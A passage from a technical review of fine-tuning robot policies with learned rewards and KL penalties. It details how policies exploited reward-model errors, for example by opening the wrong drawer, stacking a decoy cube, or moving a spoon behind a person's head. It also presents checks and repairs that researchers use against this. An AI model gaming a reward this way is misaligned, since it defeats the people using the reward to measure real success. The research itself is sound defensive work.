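The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. Something close to this happened in 20,992 rollouts from the second base policy and the policies trained from it. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but successes scored above wrong-object failures only 37% of the time. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures.

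Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by rescoring stored videos with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the average score of rollouts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the score does depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", the same rollouts averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for rollouts that had actually opened the top drawer. Robometer detected that a drawer had been opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction, and RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

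Robometer's training pairs included videos of other tasks, but a random pair from a million recordings rarely shows the same action on two objects in the same scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such pairs to the training data. Rescoring is also a useful test because it needs no new rollouts.

### Why wrong-object failures grow

The exact solution for training under a KL penalty, given earlier, explains why success and wrong-object failures rise together. Adding up its probabilities over the rollouts that share an outcome $c$, such as success, gives the new frequency of that outcome:

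$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Under weak optimization β is large, $r/\beta$ is small, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Writing $\bar r_c$ for the average reward of the outcome and $\bar r$ for the average over all rollouts, the formula becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right).$$

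An outcome therefore becomes more common when it scores above the overall average, as fallen cups did in the earlier example, even if it scores lower than success does.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. Because successes and wrong-object failures both score far above 0.32, training should make them more common and other failures less common. The table shows the predicted changes, calculated with the exact formula and assuming for simplicity that every rollout with the same outcome gets the same score.

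| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.5, success rises by 13 points and wrong-object failures by 9, which resembles what happened in training. A better ranking would not have been enough to prevent the rise in wrong-object failures. If Robometer had scored them at 0.40, well below successes, they would still have become more common, because most of the base policy's other rollouts score so badly that the overall average would have been only 0.29.

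Luo and colleagues made the same calculation with the actual score of every rollout, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training had produced. It predicted a 9.7-point rise in success and a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

### When optimization is strong

The last row of the table is misleadingly reassuring. Wrong-object failures nearly disappear there because successes score 0.03 higher and the calculation ignores score variation within each outcome. Real scores vary from rollout to rollout, and when β is small, only the highest-scoring outcomes matter.

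The experiments with the selector that chooses among 24 noise samples reached this regime. One run used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares each rollout with others in a small group. In that run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 rollouts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on simulator completion reached 54 successes with the same 24 noise samples, so the samples did not cause the drop.

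Anyone monitoring this run would notice the falling success rate. Problems caused by weak optimization are harder to catch because the success rate rises. The selector runs also show that the outcome depends on the reward as well as the optimizer. Robometer increased wrong-object failures in all five drawer runs, whereas LIV, which measures how well the final image matches the instruction, did so in none of six.

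### Which rollouts compete

Comparing an outcome with the average over all rollouts assumes the policy can replace it with any other outcome. This assumption is reasonable for the drawer task but failed on the study's second task, in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby.

The base policy for this task had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose a cube mainly by position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, the policy mostly kept reaching for the same place and stacked the other cube. Training that makes it reach for one position more often makes it reach for the other less often, so more stacks of the decoy mean fewer stacks of the target.

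Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. With a near-red decoy, target stacks averaged 0.73 from the second position and 0.55 from the first, and decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and 0.52. When the target is in the first position, a decoy stack therefore scores higher than a target stack (0.67 against 0.55), so the rule predicts more decoy stacks. When the target is in the second position, a decoy stack scores lower (0.52 against 0.73), so decoy stacks should become rarer.

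Luo and colleagues recorded both predictions before training. When the target was in the first position, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the simulator's record of target success eliminated them. When the target was in the second position, training with Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks, and success rose to 88%.

Whether the second prediction was right depended on the choice of comparison. Decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the 0.34 average over all rollouts, so the drawer version of the rule would have predicted an increase. To apply the rule, an engineer has to know something about how the policy chooses between outcomes.

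A third placement kept the target in the first position but used a blue decoy in half of the training episodes. Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy at only 0.17, which lowered the decoy average to about 0.45, compared with 0.67 for the target. The rule now predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks, and training eliminated them for both decoy colors. The blue decoy helped even in scenes that didn't contain it, because the policy had learned to reach the same way in both kinds of scene. More varied training scenes can remove a failure without changing the reward, although this evidence comes from a single task.

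### The check before training

The rule uses only rollouts from the base policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a test with four steps:

1. Run the base policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward under consideration.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

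They applied it to nine combinations of task, base policy and reward. The scores in the table are averages over base-policy rollouts, and the last column gives the percentage of wrong-object failures before and after training.

| Task | Reward | Wrong-object score | Competing rollouts' score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase* | 14% to 25% |
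| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, second base policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase* | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, target first | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, target second | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
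| Stacking, target first, two decoy colors | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, target first | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% to 0% |

\* Prediction made after training.

All nine predictions held, with an increase counted only if it exceeded the change under the simulator's own reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards. The results are weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, because four of the studies reused the same 512 drawer rollouts and the whole set covers only two tasks. The most persuasive cases are the stacking placements, where a small change in the scene reversed both the prediction and the result.

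The check predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average for the first drawer policy and 0.36 above it for the second, but these failures increased much more for the first. Even the fuller calculation predicted a 33-point rise in success for one reward, when the actual rise was 16 points.

Across the five drawer runs with the Robometer selector, the increase in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the ordinary accuracy test, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

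The main practical difficulty is labeling the outcomes. A simulator can do it automatically, but on a physical robot someone has to watch the videos, which is manageable for a single set of base-policy rollouts. When the researchers scored videos of their 120 base-policy trials on the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall, so the check would have worked there too.

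A more serious limit is that the check only catches failures someone has named in advance. The labels in step 2 separate wrong-object failures because Luo and colleagues were looking for them. If the robot also learned to slam the drawer, those rollouts would count as successes. An engineer testing the cup robot from earlier would have to think of fallen cups and wrong cups before looking at the scores.

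The base policy must also produce the failure often enough for the test to measure it. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 rollouts. Training can still make the failure common if its score is high enough, and full fine-tuning can produce failures that the base policy never showed.

### Repairing a reward that fails the check

If a reward fails the check, gentler training only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures become more common as the policy moves away from the base policy. Luo and colleagues tried several changes to the reward itself.

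The simplest correction was to subtract the score that Robometer gives under an instruction naming the upper drawer. This should have cancelled any credit for opening the wrong drawer, but it made the ranking worse. Naming the upper drawer raised the scores of rollouts that had opened the middle one, so the subtraction penalized successes most. After the subtraction, successes outscored wrong-object failures only 19% of the time.

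A successful repair used the simulator to alter the video. After each rollout, the researchers restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames Robometer sees. They moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer when the instruction did not name it, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for opening it.

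With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as in the control runs. In the stacking placement where Robometer had increased wrong-object stacks to 69%, three runs ended with no such stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The drawer policies also kept the benefit on the physical arm, with wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

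Two controls help explain the result. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still left between 47 and 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 rollouts, so the effect comes from the reset rather than the rendering. The other control gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, training under this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the base policy's 88 successes.

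Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset objects separately. It removes credit only for moving objects that the instruction does not name, so a robot that mishandles the correct object would get the same score as before.

If labels are available, a small classifier trained on them can replace the learned reward. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labeled drawer rollouts. In six runs starting from the second base policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points on average and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score improved neither outcome further.

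### False positives

A false positive is a high reward for a rollout that hasn't achieved the goal. Wrong-object failures are one source, and the harm they do depends on how training uses the reward. The developers' recipe for Robometer penalizes the policy for every time step and ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6. In 4,464 drawer rollouts from the selector experiments, 89% of wrong-object failures would have passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes. The failures would also have passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. A policy that opens the wrong drawer would therefore be credited with success and avoid about 60 steps of penalties.

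Rewards can also come too early. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model, with no extra training, to judge whether a robot had completed its task. In a simulated nut-assembly task, the model often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. As the robot's training went on, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

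Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the model. It starts with a few demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments, and cuts each into clips that all begin at the start and end at successively later points. A second model reviews the clips the first one misjudged and proposes a more precise instruction, such as a description of what the finished task looks like. Demo2Reward keeps the new instruction if it improves the judgments, weighting the rate of correct rejections 100 times as heavily as the rate of correct acceptances.

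In a can-moving task, the share of unfinished attempts that the model wrongly accepted as successes fell from 26.1% to 0%. The share of real successes it accepted also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. This is usually a good trade, because a policy rewarded for two in three of its successes still gains nothing from stopping early, whereas a policy rewarded for lifting the can has no reason to finish the task. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the rewritten instruction worked as well as training with a hand-written success test.

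These error rates are probably too low because they come from the same clips that Gumbsch and colleagues used to choose the instruction. Each clip is also part of a correct demonstration, and none shows a robot carefully moving the wrong can, so a false-positive rate of zero is no evidence that the reward would reject that mistake.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

Some faults in a preference signal can be detected without a true measure of the outcome. If a model both scores single videos and compares pairs, it should give the higher score to the video that wins the comparison. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *TrustRoboReward* that labels from a large vision-language model broke this rule in 20.15% of pairs. RoboReward-4B's scores and comparisons were consistent only 57% of the time.

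When a model's scores and comparisons disagree about some pairs of rollouts, the choice of fine-tuning method could change what the robot learns. Reinforcement learning would use the scores and DPO the comparisons, so the two methods would push the policy in opposite directions on those pairs.

Wang and colleagues trust the comparisons, which agreed better with human experts, and change the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose four videos, listed from worst to best according to the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5. It then rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. A reward model trained on labels corrected this way reached 72% consistency. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a model could favor the wrong drawer in both its scores and its comparisons.

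### Features that merely go along with the preference

A reward can also fit its training comparisons for the wrong reason. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave an early systematic account of this problem. They trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, with labels computed from a known true reward. The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of held-out comparisons correctly. Policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward:

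| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows that a learned reward can have high accuracy and still lead to poor behavior. In nearly all the training rollouts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The correct reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. Both rewards score 5 cm in front of the mouth higher than 10 cm in front. At 5 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward gives the same penalty as at 5 cm in front, while the learned reward gives a higher score than for reaching the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

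In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward gave this policy an average of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimization can't explain the failure. Training had moved the robot into states that the comparisons hardly covered, where the learned reward was wrong. In such states, a learned reward can also give the policy no guidance, as with the near-zero scores described earlier.

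To find either fault, an engineer could stage a few rollouts that the data lack, such as one with the spoon behind the head, and check their scores. More held-out comparisons from the same source won't help, because they cover the same states. Tien and colleagues also found that removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved the resulting policy. Such inputs are easy to remove from a short list of measurements but much harder to remove from camera images. The policies in their study trained for a million steps with no base policy to stay close to, so a fine-tuned robot would probably drift less far.

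Another remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the real preference from features that accompany it in the data. If every outward-facing handle belongs to the white cup, only pairs with other cups can show which feature the owner cares about. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, automated the choice of comparisons in a set of small grid worlds. In several of them, the agent must reach a particular square while carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves, so still water can look like the goal. Their method selects the rollouts expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward and combines the answers into a single ranking. In a grid with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence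 is weak, with only five runs per method, and they did not test the method on a robot.

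## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

When the reward measures only the preference, as in *FDPP*, the KL penalty has to preserve the robot's other skills. Chen and colleagues presented the method at the ICRA robotics conference in May 2025 and ran all their experiments in simulation.

### From labeled moments to a reward

Chen and colleagues started with diffusion policies for two tasks. In Push-T, the robot uses an overhead camera image to push a T-shaped block onto a target with a round tool. In the other task, a seven-joint arm stacks a red block on a green one, and the policy receives measurements of the scene instead of an image.

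They fine-tuned these policies for three preferences. In Push-T, the tool had to stay out of a box in the bottom right of the workspace. In stacking, one preference was for a smaller horizontal offset between the centers of the two blocks, and the other was for a smaller angle between them.

For each preference, they ran the base policy and drew random pairs of moments from its rollouts. An annotator marked the better moment in each pair or called a tie. They used 1,024 labeled pairs to train a reward $\hat r$ that scores a single state of the scene. The policy outputs $T_a$ actions at a time, so the reward for an action sequence $A_t$, chosen after observations $S_t$, adds up the scores of the states that the robot passes through while executing it:

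$$r(S_t, A_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{T_a} \hat r(s_{t+j}).$$

The robot therefore earns reward throughout a rollout, both for lining the blocks up early and for leaving them lined up at the end.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that scored well, so it needs to know how that probability depends on the network's parameters. For a diffusion policy this is hard to calculate. Many different series of intermediate results can lead from the starting noise $A^K$, through $K$ denoising steps, to the same actions $A^0$. The probability of those actions is an integral over all of them:

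$$p_\theta(A^0 \mid S) = \int p(A^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, S)\; dA^1 \cdots dA^K.$$

The integral has no usable formula, because the output of a neural network appears in every factor of the product.

A single step is much simpler. The network computes a mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$A^{k-1} = \mu_\theta(A^k, S, k) + \sigma_k z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

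Each step's probability density is therefore given by a Gaussian formula. Chen and colleagues use this by treating each denoising step as a decision, an approach that other researchers had developed for image generators. Each decision takes the observations, the step number and the partly denoised actions as input, and produces the next, less noisy version of the actions. Only the last step earns a reward, the score of the finished action sequence. Training then raises the probability of every step that led to a high score. *RL-100* (2025), a method for training physical robots, uses the same approach.

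PPO updates the network. It compares the probability of each recorded step under the current network with its probability when the robot took it, and removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set fraction. Chen and colleagues shortened the chain during fine-tuning by sampling in 50 steps with DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), which is faster than the procedure normally used to train such policies.

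### A bound on the divergence

The KL divergence between the new and old distributions of final actions is intractable for the same reason, since both probabilities in its formula are integrals of the kind above. Chen and colleagues penalize an upper bound instead, which they take from earlier work by Fan and colleagues on image generators. With $p_0$ for the base policy, the bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(A^0 \mid S) \,\|\, p_0(A^0 \mid S)\big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{A^k}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, S) \,\|\, p_0(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, S)\big)\Big].$$

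The bound follows from comparing the two policies' distributions over whole paths from noise to finished actions. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between the two path distributions is exactly the right-hand side. The starting noise adds nothing because both policies draw it from the same distribution. The finished actions are only part of each path, and discarding the rest can't make the distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the finished actions is at most the divergence between the paths.

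The bound can be loose. In a two-step chain, for example, the base policy might only add noise, while the new policy adds the same noise but also shifts the first step up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.05. The shifts cancel, so the finished actions have the same distribution as before and the true divergence is zero, but the bound adds a positive term for each shift. The penalty is therefore conservative, because a large bound doesn't prove that the robot behaves differently, although a small one guarantees a small change in the actions.

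The printed objective contains a sign error. Chen and colleagues write it as the expected reward plus a non-negative weight times the bound, and they maximize it. Taken literally, this pays the policy for leaving the base policy. Their formula for the gradient has the same plus sign. A penalty needs a minus:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(S, A)\big] - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, S) \,\|\, p_0(A^{k-1} \mid A^k, S)\big)\Big].$$

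The experiments almost certainly used the correct sign, because a larger weight kept the policies closer to the base policy. Anyone implementing the method from the printed equation has to reverse the sign.

### Three preferences and their effect on the task

| Preference | Measured feature | Task success | Rollout length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a region (Push-T) | 0% to 100% of rollouts | 98% to 90% | 58 to 120 |
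| Closer stacking | Final offset 3.91 to 0.94 cm | 88% to 92% | 122 to 131 |
| Better-aligned stacking | Final angle 33.0° to 21.2° | 88% to 96% | 122 to 118 |

In Push-T, the preference conflicted with the task, and the detour around the forbidden region doubled the length of a rollout. Each episode ends after 200 steps, so some of the drop in success may come from robots running out of time rather than getting worse at pushing.

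In stacking, the preferences supported the task because well-placed blocks are also more stable. An engineer could check for this agreement before training by comparing the rewards of successful and failed base rollouts. This comparison would help little in Push-T, because 98% of base rollouts succeeded and the conflict between the preferences and the task appears only once the robot tries another route.

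Chen and colleagues describe the Push-T feature in the table as the percentage of rollouts that enter the forbidden region, which would mean that training made the robot enter it every time. The figure is much more likely to be the percentage that stay out, since they present the result as a success and the rollouts became longer because the robot had to detour around the region. Their text also says that fine-tuning shortened the stacking rollouts, but those for closer stacking became about nine steps longer.

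The changes in success are also less certain than the changes in behavior. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of test rollouts, but all the success rates are even-numbered percentages, which would fit 50 rollouts per policy. With 50 rollouts, chance could plausibly explain any of the three changes in success, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling in length.

### Why a penalty weight does not transfer

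Chen and colleagues varied the penalty weight. In Push-T, a large weight left the robot's behavior almost unchanged. Smaller weights let the robot follow the reward more closely, but when the weight was small enough, task success fell sharply. Similarly, in language models, a heavier penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The stacking results were less regular, which makes sense because a smaller weight in that task gives the policy more freedom both to follow a reward that helps the task and to lose other parts of the skill. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weight needs to be chosen carefully and list automatic tuning as future work.

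A KL weight that works in one setup may not work in another. The weight sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, and the scales of both reward and divergence depend on the setup. If every reward doubles, the weight has to double too. A learned reward has no natural scale. When the preference labels contain no contradictions, widening the gaps between scores keeps improving the fit to the comparisons, so the scale depends partly on how long the reward model trains.

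The size of the KL term depends on the sampler. Both policies add noise with the same standard deviation at a given step, so their divergence at that step is

$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_0\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

If fine-tuning shifts the mean of a sampling step by 0.05 and σ is 0.1, that step adds 0.125 nats to the KL divergence. Fifty such steps add 6.25 nats, or 25 nats if σ is 0.05. The divergence also adds up over every number in the action sequence. Eight actions for seven joints make 56 numbers, and if each shifts by 0.05 per step at σ = 0.1, the total over 50 steps is 350 nats. With the same shift per step, a five-step sampler would have a tenth of that total.

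The noise level usually falls toward the end of the denoising chain, so a late change increases the KL penalty more than an early one of the same size. If the sampler adds no noise, any change makes the penalty infinite. Chen and colleagues avoided this by running DDIM at its noisiest setting.

Luo and colleagues used the same formula, with a five-step chain, to measure how far their drawer policies had moved from the base policy. Policies trained on Robometer and policies trained on the simulator's completion record moved nearly the same distance, although only the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer much more often. A KL penalty would have been about equal for both. It can limit how far a policy follows a bad reward, but its size doesn't show whether the reward is bad.

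### Computing the divergence for VLAs

VLAs represent actions in two main ways, and the KL calculation differs between them. A token-based model such as OpenVLA represents each action as a few tokens from a fixed list. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a software framework for reinforcement learning on such models, can calculate the probability of one token, one action or a whole chunk of actions. The probability of a chunk is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

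The model gives a probability for every token $v$ in the list, so the divergence at each position is an exact sum:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{v} \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_0(v)}.$$

The exact KL divergence of a whole action chunk is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the tokens that the policy produces. If a position has two possible tokens and training raises the probability of one from 50% to 90%, the divergence at that position is 0.37 nats.

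When a policy represents actions as tokens, the KL penalty doesn't account for the physical distance between movements. If the base policy gives two movements the same probability, an equal shift in probability toward either adds the same penalty, even if one is 1 mm from the usual movement and the other is 10 cm away. For a diffusion policy, the penalty grows with the square of the shift in the movement itself.

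Flow-based models such as π0.5 also turn noise into actions over several steps. The network outputs a velocity, and the sampler follows it without adding more noise. Each step then has only one possible result, and the Gaussian formula doesn't apply. For reinforcement learning, researchers add noise to the steps. *APEX* (2026), a method for training image generators, includes a derivation of the cost of each step from the difference between the two velocities, and the same algebra works for actions. In the simplest version, with step size $\Delta$ and noise level $\sigma$, it is

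$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \frac{\Delta\, \|v_\theta - v_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Engineers choose this noise level partly to make the robot try different actions during training. Doubling it divides the measured divergence by four even if the network hasn't changed, which is another reason to report the sampler settings along with any penalty weight.

### Penalties that fade during training

The best-known experiment on removing the penalty comes from Minecraft. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained an agent to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of online video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of play. This requires a long series of items, starting with logs and planks and later including stone and iron, and the agent earned a reward for each one.

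With a KL penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Without the penalty, it stopped improving after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers think the agent lost skills it would need later before it could be rewarded for them. While it was learning to collect logs, it got no reward for being able to make a wooden pickaxe, and it had lost that ability by the time it had the materials.

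The comparison is limited because each condition had a single run and the run without a penalty needed a much lower learning rate. At the normal rate, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The penalty had replaced the bonus that usually encourages an agent to explore, so removing it appears to have left the agent with no such incentive. The experiment shows that the penalty was valuable in this training setup, but preventing forgetting may account for only part of its value.

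The researchers found that a high KL penalty weight stopped the agent from learning the reward and a low one didn't protect its skills. They therefore started the weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration, which halves it roughly every 1,400 iterations.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fading penalty on OpenVLA. They trained it with PPO on simulated manipulation tasks, rewarding task progress. The penalty kept its full weight for 100,000 steps, then shrank steadily to zero at 300,000. The table gives success after a million steps.

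| Starting weight | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 77% |
| 0.6, held constant | 86% | 75% |

Without a penalty, PPO reached 92% and 77% after two million steps. The best penalty therefore halved the training time but barely changed the final result. The weight of 0.1 did worse than no penalty at all, but this may be chance, since each setting had only one or two training runs. The largest fading weight tested worked best, so an even larger one might have done better.

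Poyarkov and colleagues measured the policy's divergence from a separate copy of OpenVLA, which they had trained on 2,000 demonstrations and which already succeeded in 82% of familiar scenes. The policy being fine-tuned started from a less trained version, so the penalty pulled it toward better behavior early on, whereas the penalty in FDPP can only hold a policy near its starting point. Both the Minecraft and the OpenVLA experiments also used forward KL, which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to actions the reference policy would take, while FDPP uses reverse KL. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about FDPP's penalty.

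An adaptive weight responds to the measured divergence rather than following a schedule fixed in advance, as a fading weight does. The engineer chooses a target divergence, and the training program raises the weight when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. This solves the problem of reward scale, because the weight rises automatically if the rewards double. But the shift that a given target allows still depends on the sampler's σ. A target of five nats allows twice as large a shift at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.05.

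Luo and colleagues also controlled KL divergence in their drawer experiments, by adjusting the learning rate so that each update moved the policy by about the same amount. This makes training runs comparable, but it limits how much the policy changes in each update rather than how much it changes in total.

### Training without a penalty

Several recent VLA methods omit the KL penalty. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains a VLA inside a learned simulation with the penalty weight set to zero. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a PPO loss with clipping, which removes the incentive for large changes in a single update, but no KL term.

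Training can work very well without a penalty. The GRPO objective in *RLinf-VLA* has no KL term either, and training with it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 54% to 84% in familiar settings and from 39% to 75% in unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, a related model trained on 130 tasks at once improved its average success rate from 42% to 98%. One OpenVLA run collapsed at around step 400. Discarding groups of rollouts that had all succeeded or all failed largely solved this, since such groups don't show which actions were better.

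Researchers need an ablation that runs the same method with and without a KL penalty to tell whether the penalty helps or hurts. Good results without the penalty are not enough. The main ablations in *RLinf-VLA* cover other choices, such as how to normalize for rollout length.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion policy that steers a mobile robot around obstacles. They claim that removing the KL penalty improves performance and cite their own ablation as confirmation, but the ablation section contains no run with a KL penalty. It compares the number of trained layers, the number of denoising steps and two parts of the GRPO objective.

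Those comparisons suggest that the method depends instead on freezing most of the network. Sheng and colleagues updated only 6.8% of the parameters, which raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 52.0% to 58.7%. When they updated the whole network, average success stayed at 52.0% and the results varied much more between runs. In *π_RL* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for π0 and π0.5, the researchers also froze the vision-language part of the model and trained only the part that produces actions. When they trained both parts, they needed a lower learning rate and fewer updates to keep training stable.

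Clipping alone is a weak substitute for a KL penalty because its limit resets with each round of data. If an action's probability can rise by 20% in each round, it can be about 38 times as high after 20 rounds. The KL penalty is based on the policy's total distance from the base policy, regardless of the number of updates.

Two papers in neighboring fields compare training with and without the penalty. *MAGNIFIED* (2026) tested penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a language-model planner for driving. The weight of 0.1 gave the fewest planned collisions and the fewest departures from the road. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained a vision-language model on spatial questions and found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, but that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. Other groups had reported better performance after removing the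 penalty, and the paper suggests that the difference may come from the particular problem it studied.

Evidence from robotics also suggests that keeping a policy close to its base policy can limit performance too much. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced a widely used method for fine-tuning diffusion policies, tested a term that rewarded actions that were likely under the base policy. The term narrowed the gap between simulation and the real robot, but the success rate in training never rose above 53%.

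### Success rewards and style rewards

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the reward. Chen and colleagues say FDPP needs a KL penalty because its reward may differ from the original task, whereas the reward in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* stays tied to that task. Training on task success tends to correct a weakened grip because dropped objects lower the reward, but a reward based only on style may not change when the robot drops something.

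Suppose training changes one setting in the cup robot's network by an amount $x$, which raises the handle score by $x$ and lowers the share of standing cups by $x^2$. If the reward contains only the handle score, a larger change always increases it. Subtracting a penalty of $2x^2$ makes the reward highest at $x = 0.25$, where the share of standing cups has fallen by about six percentage points. Adding task success to the reward with a weight of 2, instead of using the penalty, gives the same result.

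Suppose the setting affects the handle but not the grip. A reward that includes task success lets training continue because the cups are still standing, but the KL penalty stops it at the same point as before. The penalty is therefore a poor choice when the reward already measures task success.

This explains why so many methods trained on task success can drop the KL penalty. Another reason is that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the base policy even without the penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning matches the performance of training on fixed examples on a new task with much less KL divergence from the base model, and that this divergence predicts how much a model forgets.

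A success reward protects only skills that still affect the reward during training. In Minecraft, the agent lost the later skills before it could use them. A robot learning a long task could similarly forget the last stage while it is still learning the first. The reward also doesn't protect skills for tasks that are absent from training. Training on 130 tasks together partly avoids this problem, because forgetting any one lowers the average reward.

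Learned rewards for task success fall between the two cases. They represent the task, but a policy can exploit their mistakes, as the drawer policies did. Methods that use these rewards differ on whether to include a KL penalty. *SRPO* (2025), which trains VLAs on a learned measure of progress, keeps it. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* describes training with a vision-language model as the judge and no penalty, although the runs lasted at most 50 training steps.

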